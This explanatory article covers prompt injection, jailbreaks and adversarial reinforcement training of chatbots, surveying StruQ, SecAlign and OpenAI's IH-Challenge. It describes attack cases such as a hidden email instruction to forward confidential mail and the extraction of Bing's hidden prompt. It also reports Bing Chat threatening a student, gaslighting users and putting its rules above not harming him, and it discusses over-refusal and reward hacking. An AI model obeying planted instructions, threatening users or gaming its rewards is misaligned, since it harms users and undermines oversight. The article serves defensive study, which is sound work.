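# Reinforcement Training Against Retrieval Failures in Chatbots, and the Contest Between Attack and Repair

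## How chatbots use retrieved text and how they are trained to resist it

A retrieval failure occurs when something in the text a chatbot fetched while answering causes it to misbehave. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can search the web, open pages, and read a user's email and files. The material they fetch, which includes web pages, emails, documents and the output of other software, is usually called *retrieved content*. Strangers write much of it, and some of them write it to make chatbots misbehave. Developers respond in part by training models on situations where they have failed, or might fail, and rewarding them for behaving correctly. Critics call this a cat-and-mouse game, because an attacker can always write something new. How fair that criticism is depends on whether the training protects against attacks it didn't include.

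### From a question to an answer

The core of a chatbot is a language model, a program that takes in a sequence of *tokens* (words and fragments of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. It adds a token to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A model can't look anything up on its own, but it can write a request in an agreed form, which ordinary software outside the model recognises and carries out.

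OpenAI's guide to its web search tool describes the usual process. The model either answers at once or searches the web, depending on the user's question. After searching, it can open a page and look for a phrase in it, and OpenAI's reasoning models can refine their searches as results come in. Programmers can set roughly how much of the search text reaches the model. The user gets an answer with links to sources, often fewer than the model consulted.

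Security depends on where the fetched text goes. OpenAI (2025) published the exact layout that its gpt-oss models use, with a question about the weather in San Francisco as an example. The sequence starts with a system message containing the date and some general settings, followed by the developer's instructions (to use a friendly tone, plus a list of available tools) and the user's question. The model writes a short note that it needs the weather tool, writes a request naming the city, and stops. Outside software runs the tool and adds the result, sunny and 20 degrees, as another message. The whole sequence then goes back into the model, which continues from the end with either an answer or another request.

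Special tokens mark where each message starts and what kind of source it came from. But the messages form one sequence, and the model runs the same computation over every part of it. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can send a database its commands and untrusted input separately, and the database engine will then never run the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

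OpenAI trains its models to rank the sources of messages in an instruction hierarchy, with tool results at the bottom. This ranking is a learned tendency, so it can fail. Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) found in *TRACER* that the same attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% of the time in retrieved content, even though retrieved content should be trusted least. A planted passage also stays in the sequence, so it can affect every later step of a long task.

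### Obeying, believing and imitating

In the best-known retrieval failure, a chatbot obeys instructions that a third party has planted in the text. Planting them is called *indirect prompt injection*. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to read the day's emails and draft replies to meeting requests, but one email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward confidential messages to an outside address. Attackers can also have less serious aims than theft. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an apartment listing with hidden text meant to get that apartment recommended, whatever the user asked for.

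Estimates of how often such attacks work vary considerably by source. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios, tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks succeeded, and greater capability alone did not make a model safer. In March 2026, however, OpenAI wrote that most of the attacks on ChatGPT it knew about fail. Both can be true because researchers choose the attacks in a benchmark, while a company can count only the real attempts it notices.

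A chatbot can also repeat a planted falsehood as fact without following any instruction. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain recounts publishing an article on his own little-read website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. The contest was fictional, and Germain ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, both Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked. The search worked and the summary was accurate. This makes the failure awkward to train against, because the purpose of searching is to use what pages report.

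A chatbot may also imitate what it has read, taking on its tone or persona. Microsoft's Bing Chat was an early public case in February 2023. A cruder case was Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that Grok produced antisemitic replies on July 8, 2025, which xAI blamed on an update that left it susceptible to users' existing posts. A statement from Grok's account, which Willison (2025) reproduces, traced the behaviour to instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so its replies in hateful threads were hateful too.

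Grok's operators had more or less asked for imitation. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models imitate without being asked. They simulated 200 pairs of discussion threads that were identical except for the first responder, which was hostile in one version and constructive in the other. The later participants were copies of the same model with a neutral prompt, and a classifier scored their messages for toxicity from 0 to 1. When those participants could read the full thread, the hostile opening raised their average score by 0.27. When they saw only a running summary, the average rise was 0.01, but in the hostile version one reply in twenty still scored about 0.68 or higher, although every summary had passed as harmless. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and by now old, and the threads were artificial, so the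 numbers won't transfer to a current chatbot, though the direction of the effect probably will.

A chatbot's persona can also change without hostile text. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift from the usual assistant manner over long coding sessions, and the amount varied widely across 23 models. Attributing a change in persona to a web page therefore requires a comparison like that of Wang and colleagues, in which only the page differs.

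### Why refusing is not enough

People often confuse indirect prompt injection with the *jailbreak*, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. The difference matters for training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by who controls the input. In a jailbreak, the request itself is harmful, so a refusal is a complete success. In an injection, the user is innocent, and the planted instruction sits next to material that the model has to read to do its job. A chatbot that abandons a whole inbox because of a suspicious line in one email has blocked the attack but failed to reply to the user's meeting requests.

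A good response ignores instructions planted in the retrieved text and finishes the user's task. Falsehoods and hostile tone in a source call for a similar response, since the user still wants whatever is reliable in it.

### Three ways to train a model

Training adjusts a model's numerical weights to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. In the simplest method, *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect inputs with good answers, and training makes those exact answers more likely. To apply this to injections, He and colleagues first record what a model does on a clean page. They then plant an instruction in the page and train the model to produce the same actions as before. Because the model sees only the correct actions during training, it does not learn how to recover once it departs from them.

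*Reinforcement learning* works on the model's own attempts instead. The model produces several answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores go back to people: raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. That suits qualities like politeness, which are hard to write down as a rule. (A relative of this method, which OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes, learns from such pairs of answers too, but needs no separate reward model.)

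With an automatic grader, a program supplies the score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a grader that marks every candidate response, after which training shifts the weights towards the high scorers. A common version compares attempts within a group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times. Two attempts pass, scoring 1, and six fail, scoring 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training pushes the model towards the passing attempts and away from the failing ones. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

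Targeted reinforcement training applies reinforcement learning to one failure scenario. Anthropic builds simulated web pages containing prompt injections and rewards Claude for recognising the malicious instructions and not following them. Training a model on attacks designed to defeat it is called *adversarial training*, and it can use examples for the model to copy as well as rewards.

A lot hangs on what exactly the grader checks. If it only checks that the attack failed, a model can earn full marks by refusing everything. He and colleagues set out a stricter reward:

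reward = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the model completed the user's task and 0 if not, and A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's task. The reward is 1 only if the model completes the user's task and not the attacker's. Obeying the attacker and giving up both score 0. This is an improvement, but a score of 0 doesn't show which of the two mistakes the model made.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) try to discourage shortcuts of this kind in *IH-Challenge*, such as a model learning the rule "if you see a password, refuse". They include harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one for a password that the instructions describe as not confidential, and count a refusal as a failure. They also grade with short Python programs where they can, because a model in training tends to find outputs that fool a vague judge, a problem known as *reward hacking*. These programs can check whether an email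 was sent, but are much less useful for judging whether a claim is true or a reply sounds spiteful. This is one reason why training against planted instructions is easier to set up than training against the other two failures.

### What the numbers measure

The main measure in this field is the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its aim. It means little without the *benign utility*, the share of ordinary tasks that a model completes when there is no attack. Benign utility can fall through *over-refusal*, when a model refuses or abandons legitimate work because it resembles an attack. Training on attacks can lower benign utility considerably. He and colleagues trained two small open models on attacks and then gave them 97 clean tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of the tasks before training, 15–16% after supervised fine-tuning and 26–30% after reinforcement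 learning. Qwen3-4B completed 62% before training, 49–54% after supervised fine-tuning and 55–61% after reinforcement learning.

The kind of attack matters just as much. A *static attack* is written in advance and does not change in response to the defence. A *held-out attack* was absent from training, so it tests whether the model learned anything beyond its examples. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises because they know how the defence works or have watched earlier attempts fail. In the tests by He and colleagues, the attacking software had about 250 tries at each task.

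Here are invented results for one model before training and for two different ways its training might turn out.

| Out of 100 tasks | Before training | Result 1: overcautious | Result 2: narrowly trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, no attack (benign utility) | 90 | 60 | 88 |
| Refused or abandoned, no attack (over-refusal) | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| Static attack from the training set succeeds | 40 | 2 | 2 |
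| Held-out static attack succeeds | 40 | 4 | 9 |
| Adaptive attack succeeds | 75 | 15 | 60 |

Attacks from the training set succeed against each trained model only 2% of the time. The overcautious model achieves this by refusing about a third of its legitimate tasks. The narrowly trained model is still useful and also does well against static attacks that weren't in its training set, but an attacker who keeps trying succeeds on 60 out of 100 tasks.

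An attack's success rate also means different things depending on whether it counts attempts or tasks. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, an attacker who makes a hundred independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Real attackers can find out that the training exists. Anthropic lists it among the protections on the help page for Claude in Chrome, its browser extension, and He and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence. OpenAI writes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it retrains its browser agent on newly discovered attacks and expects adversaries to keep adapting. A good score on existing attacks therefore can't show whether training on known failures protects a chatbot against content written later by someone who knows about the training.

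## Bing Chat in February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Within days the chatbot was insulting some users, and it threatened a student after finding his posts about it. The episode led observers to opposite conclusions about what training can fix.

### The sequence of events

Microsoft announced Bing Chat on February 7, according to Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat*. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, obtained the chatbot's initial prompt, a hidden list of rules for dealing with users. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) calls this a prompt injection, but Liu typed the commands himself, so it was closer to a jailbreak.

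Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, extracted a similar list of rules and posted a screenshot on Twitter. The rules included the chatbot's internal codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. Five days later, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew about him. It listed correct details from public sources, then wrote that he was talented and curious but also "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", and ended the message with a smiley face. Von Hagen posted the exchange on February 14. In his post, which My Modern Met reproduces, the chatbot also wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you".

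TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* reports that the chatbot had found von Hagen's earlier tweet. This was an unusual retrieval failure because the tweet was about the chatbot that read it. The tweet wasn't false or hostile, and von Hagen hadn't planted it to steer a chatbot.

Other users showed the chatbot its press coverage on purpose, and Ars Technica described its hostile replies. In *AI #1*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists a conversation in which the chatbot called an article about itself misleading, unfair and a hoax. In another, it called the person who wrote a prompt injection attack its enemy, then said the same of the user, who had insisted the attack was real.

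Microsoft responded on the evening of February 15, according to GeekWire. The next morning, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a long conversation in which the chatbot repeatedly declared its love for him.

### What Microsoft said and changed

Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, its post on the first week, that the chatbot could become repetitive or slip out of its intended tone in conversations of 15 or more questions. It explained that long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes reflects the tone of the person asking. Microsoft added that most users wouldn't run into the tone problem because it took a lot of prompting. The company did not discuss von Hagen's case. It planned to send the model four times as much search data for some factual questions, so it was treating retrieved text as a way to fix wrong answers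 while users were finding that it could also cause problems.

Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive working on Bing, gave a more technical account on Twitter, writing that the system had trouble keeping track of who had said what. After enough rude messages, the model started to predict the user's next line instead of replying to it. Once the text contained an argument, the most likely continuation was more argument.

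Within days Microsoft capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. In its announcement, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, it noted that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft later raised the session limit to six turns and let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies.

A turn limit ends the conversation however the model behaves, which prevents long quarrels. It does much less about von Hagen's problem, because when a user asks about a named person, the chatbot can retrieve a page about that person on the first turn.

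### Branwen's explanation

ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, rarely behaved like this unless someone tried to make it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed an explanation, and Willison summarised it on February 19 in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Branwen suspected that Bing's model hadn't. In his account, OpenAI gave Microsoft a stronger model, probably an early GPT-4, but kept back the user feedback and paid ratings that had shaped ChatGPT. Microsoft was in a hurry to beat Google, so its engineers took the quick option of fine-tuning the model on sample dialogues.

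This would also explain why conversations got worse as they went on. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so one strange reply could make the next one stranger. Branwen thought reinforcement learning was why ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner. Live search made conversations less predictable, since it could insert almost anything from the web into them.

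Branwen's evidence was circumstantial. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the model, had described her team's preparations at some length. The team had the model play a hostile user in thousands of simulated conversations with Bing, then used it to classify the results. Bird mentioned fine-tuning but not human feedback of the kind OpenAI used. On March 1, Parakhin wrote that Bing's new chat modes involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Branwen took this as a hint that Bing had only just begun such training, but it could equally mean that Bing had used it all along.

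Branwen later added a note saying that the theory had been confirmed. Microsoft confirmed part of it on March 14, the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, when Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi said that Bing's testers had been using an early version of the model for five weeks. But in the statement GeekWire quotes, he doesn't mention how the model was trained.

The best evidence for the missing feedback training came in June 2023. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in the year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. The Journal's unnamed sources said OpenAI had expected that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. Branwen called this further proof. It fits his theory well, but "further training" could equally mean more feedback training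 or a first round of it, and one of his later notes says only that the model had received "little or no" RLHF. He is probably right about the haste, but nobody has publicly established that Microsoft skipped feedback training altogether.

### Other explanations

Some of the people discussing Branwen's theory blamed the hidden prompt. The chatbot kept describing its rules as "confidential and permanent", even where "permanent" made no sense, which suggests that it was repeating wording from the prompt. Instructions to resist manipulation might also have led it to treat a curious user as an attacker. TechRadar offered a similar explanation for the threat to von Hagen, pointing to the rule about the codename. Branwen distrusted the leaked rules, partly because some versions described abilities that the system couldn't have had. But Microsoft told The Verge that the leaks did contain its rules,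 so they were at least partly genuine. If the prompt was to blame, Microsoft could have fixed the problem by rewriting a page of text.

It is also possible that Microsoft did use feedback training and got it wrong. One commenter suggested that the company had rewarded the model for playing a badly chosen character. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* lists more mundane possibilities, such as too little data, poor data or a worse version of the algorithm.

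Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of current AI, raised a more troubling possibility in an article that Communications of the ACM republished. He suggested that Microsoft may have applied feedback training that worked on an older model to the new one, where it failed. Marcus compared this to a DeepMind program that learned to play the Atari game Breakout but failed when the paddle was a few pixels higher. If he was right, developers couldn't assume that a fix would carry over to the next model, and might have to redo the training each time.

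Microsoft's own explanation, long chats, accounts for some of the transcripts, and so does retrieval. Pages about Sydney may have triggered hostility, but the chatbot was also prone to it without them, even when nobody had mentioned Sydney. On February 12 a user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet because its release date was December 2022, although it also gave the current date as February 2023. Willison included the resulting argument among his examples of the chatbot "gaslighting" people. Another user asked about ASCII art, pictures made from keyboard characters, and got a defensive reply. In logs apparently from a trial in November 2022, months before von Hagen posted the chatbot's rules, it called a user "desperate or delusional".

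### Skipped training or an endless supply of bugs

If Microsoft had only skipped a step, the obvious remedy was to add it. One commenter found this reassuring, because Bing's behaviour would then not be evidence against feedback training as OpenAI practised it. Branwen agreed, but pointed out that people were already breaking ChatGPT, which did have that training. He compared the situation to a type of bug in C programs.

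A C program that reads a name might set aside enough memory for 20 characters. C doesn't automatically check that the name fits, so if a stranger sends 200 characters, the extra 180 overwrite the neighbouring memory. That memory may include the address of the instructions the program should run after it has dealt with the name. An attacker who works out which characters will overwrite that address can make the program run instructions that arrived as part of the "name".

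When programmers find such a bug, they can fix it by adding a check on the length of the name. But a large program may lack the same check in many other places, and attackers need only one. Specialists had known about these bugs since the 1960s, and an article in 1996 showed a wide audience how to exploit them. Branwen complained that C programmers spent the next three decades patching individual bugs because they didn't want slower programs or a new language that would do the checking for them.

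He saw the same attitude at Microsoft. Parakhin replied to a screenshot of a trick by saying that it no longer worked, and joked that his team would never ship improvements if closing loopholes kept distracting it.

The comparison describes the attack better than the repair. In both cases, a program takes in text from a stranger and treats some of it as instructions. Branwen likened fetching a web page to downloading unknown code and running it with full privileges. The repairs differ because a length check protects one spot in one program, while training changes weights that a model uses for everything, so practice on one attack might help against others. However, training only makes a bad reply less likely, whereas a correct length check works every time.

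Branwen expected reinforcement learning to hold up against attackers better than training a model to copy sample dialogues. When another commenter asked for evidence, he replied that he believed the research papers had shown this somewhere, but gave no figures. Whether language models have a flaw as deep as C's is a larger question, but researchers can measure how far training against one attack carries over to another.

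### Pages about Sydney as retrieved content

If a chatbot searches the web, people writing about a bug might bring it back after it has been patched, which doesn't happen with a C program. Bing's chatbot had no memory of past conversations, but users posted its strangest replies, journalists wrote about them, and the search engine indexed the results, sometimes very quickly. When another user later asked about Sydney, those pages could become part of the text that the model was continuing. Branwen argued that the web had in effect become the chatbot's long-term memory, including a description of the character it was supposed to be.

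He also reported, based on other people's screenshots, that Bing had begun to retrieve his own comments. He warned anyone testing the chatbot after February 16 that its answers about itself might come from what people had been writing.

Later chatbots can retrieve the same pages, whatever Microsoft does to its own model. They may also have learned about Sydney in training, because developers train models on text from the web. A year and a half later, Branwen pointed to Sydney-like replies from a version of Llama-3.1-405B that Meta had released without training it to be an assistant. He expected commercial models to have learned the character too, but thought it would be hard to bring out in ordinary use. The evidence for this is anecdotal, and users who prompt hard enough for Sydney may be getting what they asked for. The evidence for retrieval is firmer, because Bing Chat based a threat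 on what von Hagen had written about it five days earlier.

### Where the cat-and-mouse description came from

In December 2022, two months before Bing Chat launched, the blogger Scott Alexander applied the phrase "cat-and-mouse game" to a contest between chatbot companies and journalists. In his account, a company tries to stop its chatbot from saying anything offensive, and journalists trick the chatbot into doing so and publish the result. The company then withdraws the chatbot or promises to do better, and the cycle repeats with another company. The journalists typed in these jailbreaks themselves, and the main damage was embarrassment.

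Alexander noted that punishing a model for one offensive statement also makes it less likely to produce similar ones, but he doubted how far this could go. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence and needed about 6,000 examples of failures to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. At that pace, cutting failures by a factor of a thousand would take about 60,000 examples, and the rate would still not be zero. He thought OpenAI might eventually reach the usual standard of computer security, where an intelligence agency and a few obsessives can break in but everyone else gives up.

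The commands that first exposed Bing's rules stopped working after Microsoft adjusted its controls. But one user in the discussion of Branwen's theory reported extracting the rules many times and noticing that they changed after an update. The contest now concerned a single product, with patches instead of public promises. When critics use the phrase today, they usually mean this kind of contest, and the attacker is often a stranger who plants text for a chatbot to find.

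A developer has a better chance of fixing a weakness when a journalist finds it, because the journalist aims to publish the trick and the developer can then train against it. Someone stealing email has every reason to keep a successful trick secret.

### What one case can show

Von Hagen's experience shows that an innocent page about a chatbot can lead to a hostile answer, but not how often this happened. Users chose which conversations to post, and many of the people interpreting them had never used the system, including Branwen and Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. Karnofsky explained in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* that he was relying on tweets and articles. He answered "yes and no" to whether Bing showed the first signs of the dangers he had written about.

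The cause is even harder to determine. Bing's chatbot differed from ChatGPT in its model, its prompt and its access to live search, and probably in its training as well. Later events don't help much, because Microsoft shortened the conversations, added the choice of tones and changed the models within a few weeks. Any of these changes could have made the chatbot calmer.

If Branwen was right, Bing's model had received little or no feedback training, so the episode didn't test whether such training works. Testing that would require training only one of two copies of the same model, then showing both the same pages, including kinds the training had never covered.

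## Experiments in which reinforcement training carried over to new attacks

Researchers began publishing comparisons of trained and untrained models in 2024. The early experiments mostly taught models to reproduce or prefer good answers. OpenAI's IH-Challenge, which used reinforcement learning, followed in March 2026.

### StruQ, the instruction hierarchy and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) treats prompt injection as a new case of an old security problem, in which commands and data share a channel. One of its examples is the early payphone network, which sent control signals as tones over the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could make free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into the handset. Telephone engineers eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel.

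StruQ tries to make a language model treat the developer's instruction and outside text differently. Software in front of the model puts the two in separate parts of the input, with reserved tokens between them, and removes imitations of those tokens from the outside text. The model still has to learn what the separation means, so some training examples include an extra instruction in the outside text, paired with an answer that responds only to the developer's instruction.

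After this training, every hand-written attack that the team tried succeeded less than 2% of the time. Attacks found by automated search succeeded more often. One method, TAP, has a second model repeatedly rewrite the attack. TAP's success rate on a Llama model fell from 97% to 9%. Another method, GCG, uses the target model's gradients (a measure of how each token affects the output) to find strings that work. Its success rate fell less, from 97% to 58%. StruQ's training had included neither method.

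At OpenAI, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, replaced the two channels with several ranks. A model can't ignore everything below the top rank, because most lower-ranked instructions are legitimate. So the researchers created two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

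The researchers treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting. To produce training examples, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it for misleading the original model. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the planted text weren't there.

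For comparison, Wallace and colleagues gave another copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo similar training without the hierarchy examples. They deliberately left some attacks out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser, attempts to extract passwords, and jailbreaks. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on the omitted attacks. The model trained on the hierarchy examples did worse on two tests designed to catch it rejecting harmless requests. The team also expected that powerful attacks would probably still work.

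OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the model in July 2024 and found that the method made little difference to common prompt injections (Willison, 2024, *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*).

Sizhe Chen, who had led the work on StruQ, returned to its weakness against automated search. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that StruQ's training objective was incomplete. For an attacked input *x* and a good answer *y*, StruQ minimises

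loss = −log p(*y* | *x*)

which makes the good answer more likely. In a classifier with a handful of labels, raising the probability of one label necessarily lowers the others. But a language model can produce a vast number of answers, so the good answer can become more likely while the one the attacker wants stays likely too. SecAlign therefore shows the model both answers and trains it to prefer the good one, using direct preference optimisation.

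The training used only two simple types of attack. In the first tests, hand-written attacks succeeded 0% of the time, and attacks found by automated search usually succeeded less than 10% of the time. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later broke fine-tuned defences of this kind with attacks designed for the models' architecture.

### What the standard reward pays for

StruQ and SecAlign train on answers prepared in advance, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for whatever the model does. He and colleagues use the usual defence reward, U × (1 − A), which is positive only when the model completes the user's task and not the attacker's.

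The earlier example of meeting requests and a planted instruction to forward confidential messages has four possible outcomes. The last two columns show the scores that simpler rewards would give.

| What the chatbot does | User's task (U) | Attacker's task (A) | U × (1 − A) | Block the attack only (1 − A) | Finish the task only (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the replies | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
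| Drafts the replies and forwards the messages | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 |
| Stops without doing either | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| Forwards the messages and drafts nothing | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 |

If the reward depended only on finishing the task, the model could earn it despite a leak that the user may never notice. Multiplying the two conditions prevents this and stops the model from earning reward by refusing everything. He and colleagues also mix in tasks with no attack, where the reward is just U, so the model practices ordinary work.

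Because leaking confidential messages and stopping early both score 0, training discourages them equally. A developer could give a partial reward for stopping early, but if that reward were 0.2, the model would do better by stopping whenever its chance of earning the full reward was below 20%.

### How IH-Challenge trains a model

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI define the instruction hierarchy as a procedure. It starts with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and works down the ranks from system to developer, user and tool. Let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*. Then

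Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If a developer requires a particular data format and the user asks for Spanish, the model should produce Spanish in that format. If a tool result then contains an instruction to write ordinary prose, no response can follow all three instructions, so the model should ignore the one in the tool result.

Taken literally, this rule would allow some planted instructions. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to add a link, a summary with the link satisfies both the user's request and the planted instruction, so the rule would allow it. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this problem by treating all instructions on web pages as instructions to ignore. Guo and colleagues call tool messages untrusted, but the attacks in their published training examples are in user or developer messages.

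Each training task has a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that grades the response. Some tasks have a single rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, while others combine two to six rules. In the reading tasks, the model must find something in a message, such as the last city mentioned, and report it in a strict format. The remaining tasks penalize the model for refusing harmless requests that look forbidden. An attacker model writes these requests, for instance by rewording a request for a dummy PIN so that it looks like a request for the secret one.

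The tasks are deliberately easy. If they required counting, an attacker could win by making the model count thousands of words, and training would teach the model to count instead of teaching it whom to obey. A program grades the answers, which avoids the mistakes a language model can make as a judge. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to label a message's sentiment in lower case, and the attacker asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but a language model judge ruled that the attacker had won, so training on that ruling would have penalized a correct answer.

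Another model, which has no safety guardrails, writes the attacks. It drafts a message for the empty slot, tries it on the current version of the model in training, sees whether the grader passed the response, and revises the message. It repeats this until it stops or runs out of tries. The final message goes into the task, which is then used to train the model under attack. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a model that keeps getting stronger.

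### GPT-5-Mini before and after training

OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5-Mini and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Across 16 benchmarks, the average share of tests in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, which cut failures by nearly two thirds.

Some of the benchmarks used familiar tasks with held-out attacks, such as messages posing as new system instructions, and others used unfamiliar tasks. On one version of TensorTrust, a public collection of attacks that people wrote for an online game, robustness rose from 0.76 to 0.91. In an internal test with a tutor that must not give away an answer, it rose from 0.96 to 0.99. The score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86.

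The training also improved behaviour that no short program could grade. When the system message contained a written safety policy, training reduced the rate of unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7%. This is good evidence that the model learned more than how to pass its training tasks.

GPT-5-Mini-R did slightly worse than GPT-5-Mini on two measures of chat quality. Its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists both drops under the heading "No capability regressions". Scores on science and mathematics did hold steady, but users would probably notice worse chat answers sooner than a decline in those subjects.

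The team also repeated the training with some kinds of task removed. All the figures below are averages, and higher is better.

| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without the over-refusal tasks | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Only the combined-rule and reading tasks | 92.4% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 75.1% |

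Removing the over-refusal tasks made the model look slightly more secure but reduced its helpfulness by 16 points, so a comparison based only on robustness and safety would have favored the less helpful model.

The last version had no over-refusal tasks either, yet it was nearly as helpful as the full one, so the single-rule tasks may have taught the model to refuse. A plain refusal keeps a PIN secret, but it usually fails a task that also requires a certain format and a certain word.

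### Attackers who kept trying

Guo and colleagues then paid 127 remote workers in the United States, with education ranging from high school to doctorates, to attack the models and refine their attempts as they went. Each worker received ten combinations of a model and a type of task. For every worker assigned to a combination, OpenAI put $30 into a pot, and the workers who succeeded split it. A typical pot held $510. A trick that nobody else found earned the most, so workers had a reason not to share their tricks.

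| Target | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with output monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The workers tried harder against the trained model and still succeeded about a third as often. The same model also served as the output monitor, checking each response for violations of the hierarchy, and an attack counted as a failure if it found one. Workers made fewer attempts when the monitor was on, which may account for some of the further drop, but their success per attempt also fell.

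This test is more demanding than a fixed list of attacks, but its 19 types of task came from IH-Challenge, so the model faced new attackers on familiar tasks. Even so, determined people who were not required to have expertise in the subject broke roughly one task in nine.

Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker, a version of GPT-5 without its safety guardrails, by rewarding it whenever GPT-5-Mini-R broke the hierarchy. GPT-5-Mini-R's weights stayed frozen. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate gradually climbed. Adding the output monitor slowed the attacker's progress considerably, even though the monitor had done little for GPT-5-Mini-R on the static benchmarks.

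Freezing the defender favours the attacker, because in practice a developer can retrain a model after seeing new attacks. But a released model stays fixed between updates, and an attacker can use that time. Guo and colleagues suggest training both sides at once, but had not yet tried it.

An attacker trained by reinforcement can't learn from a defender it never beats, because it gets no reward. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) got around this by training an attacker on a series of increasingly robust models. Frontier models and leading defences remained vulnerable to the attacker, which also worked on models and benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

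### How much of this applies to retrieved content

Most of the IH-Challenge results concern messages from users and developers. The paid workers and the trained attacker worked on IH-Challenge tasks. The average over 16 benchmarks appears to leave out the injection tests, which the paper reports separately. Only two benchmarks tested instructions planted in tool results, and one also included other conflicts.

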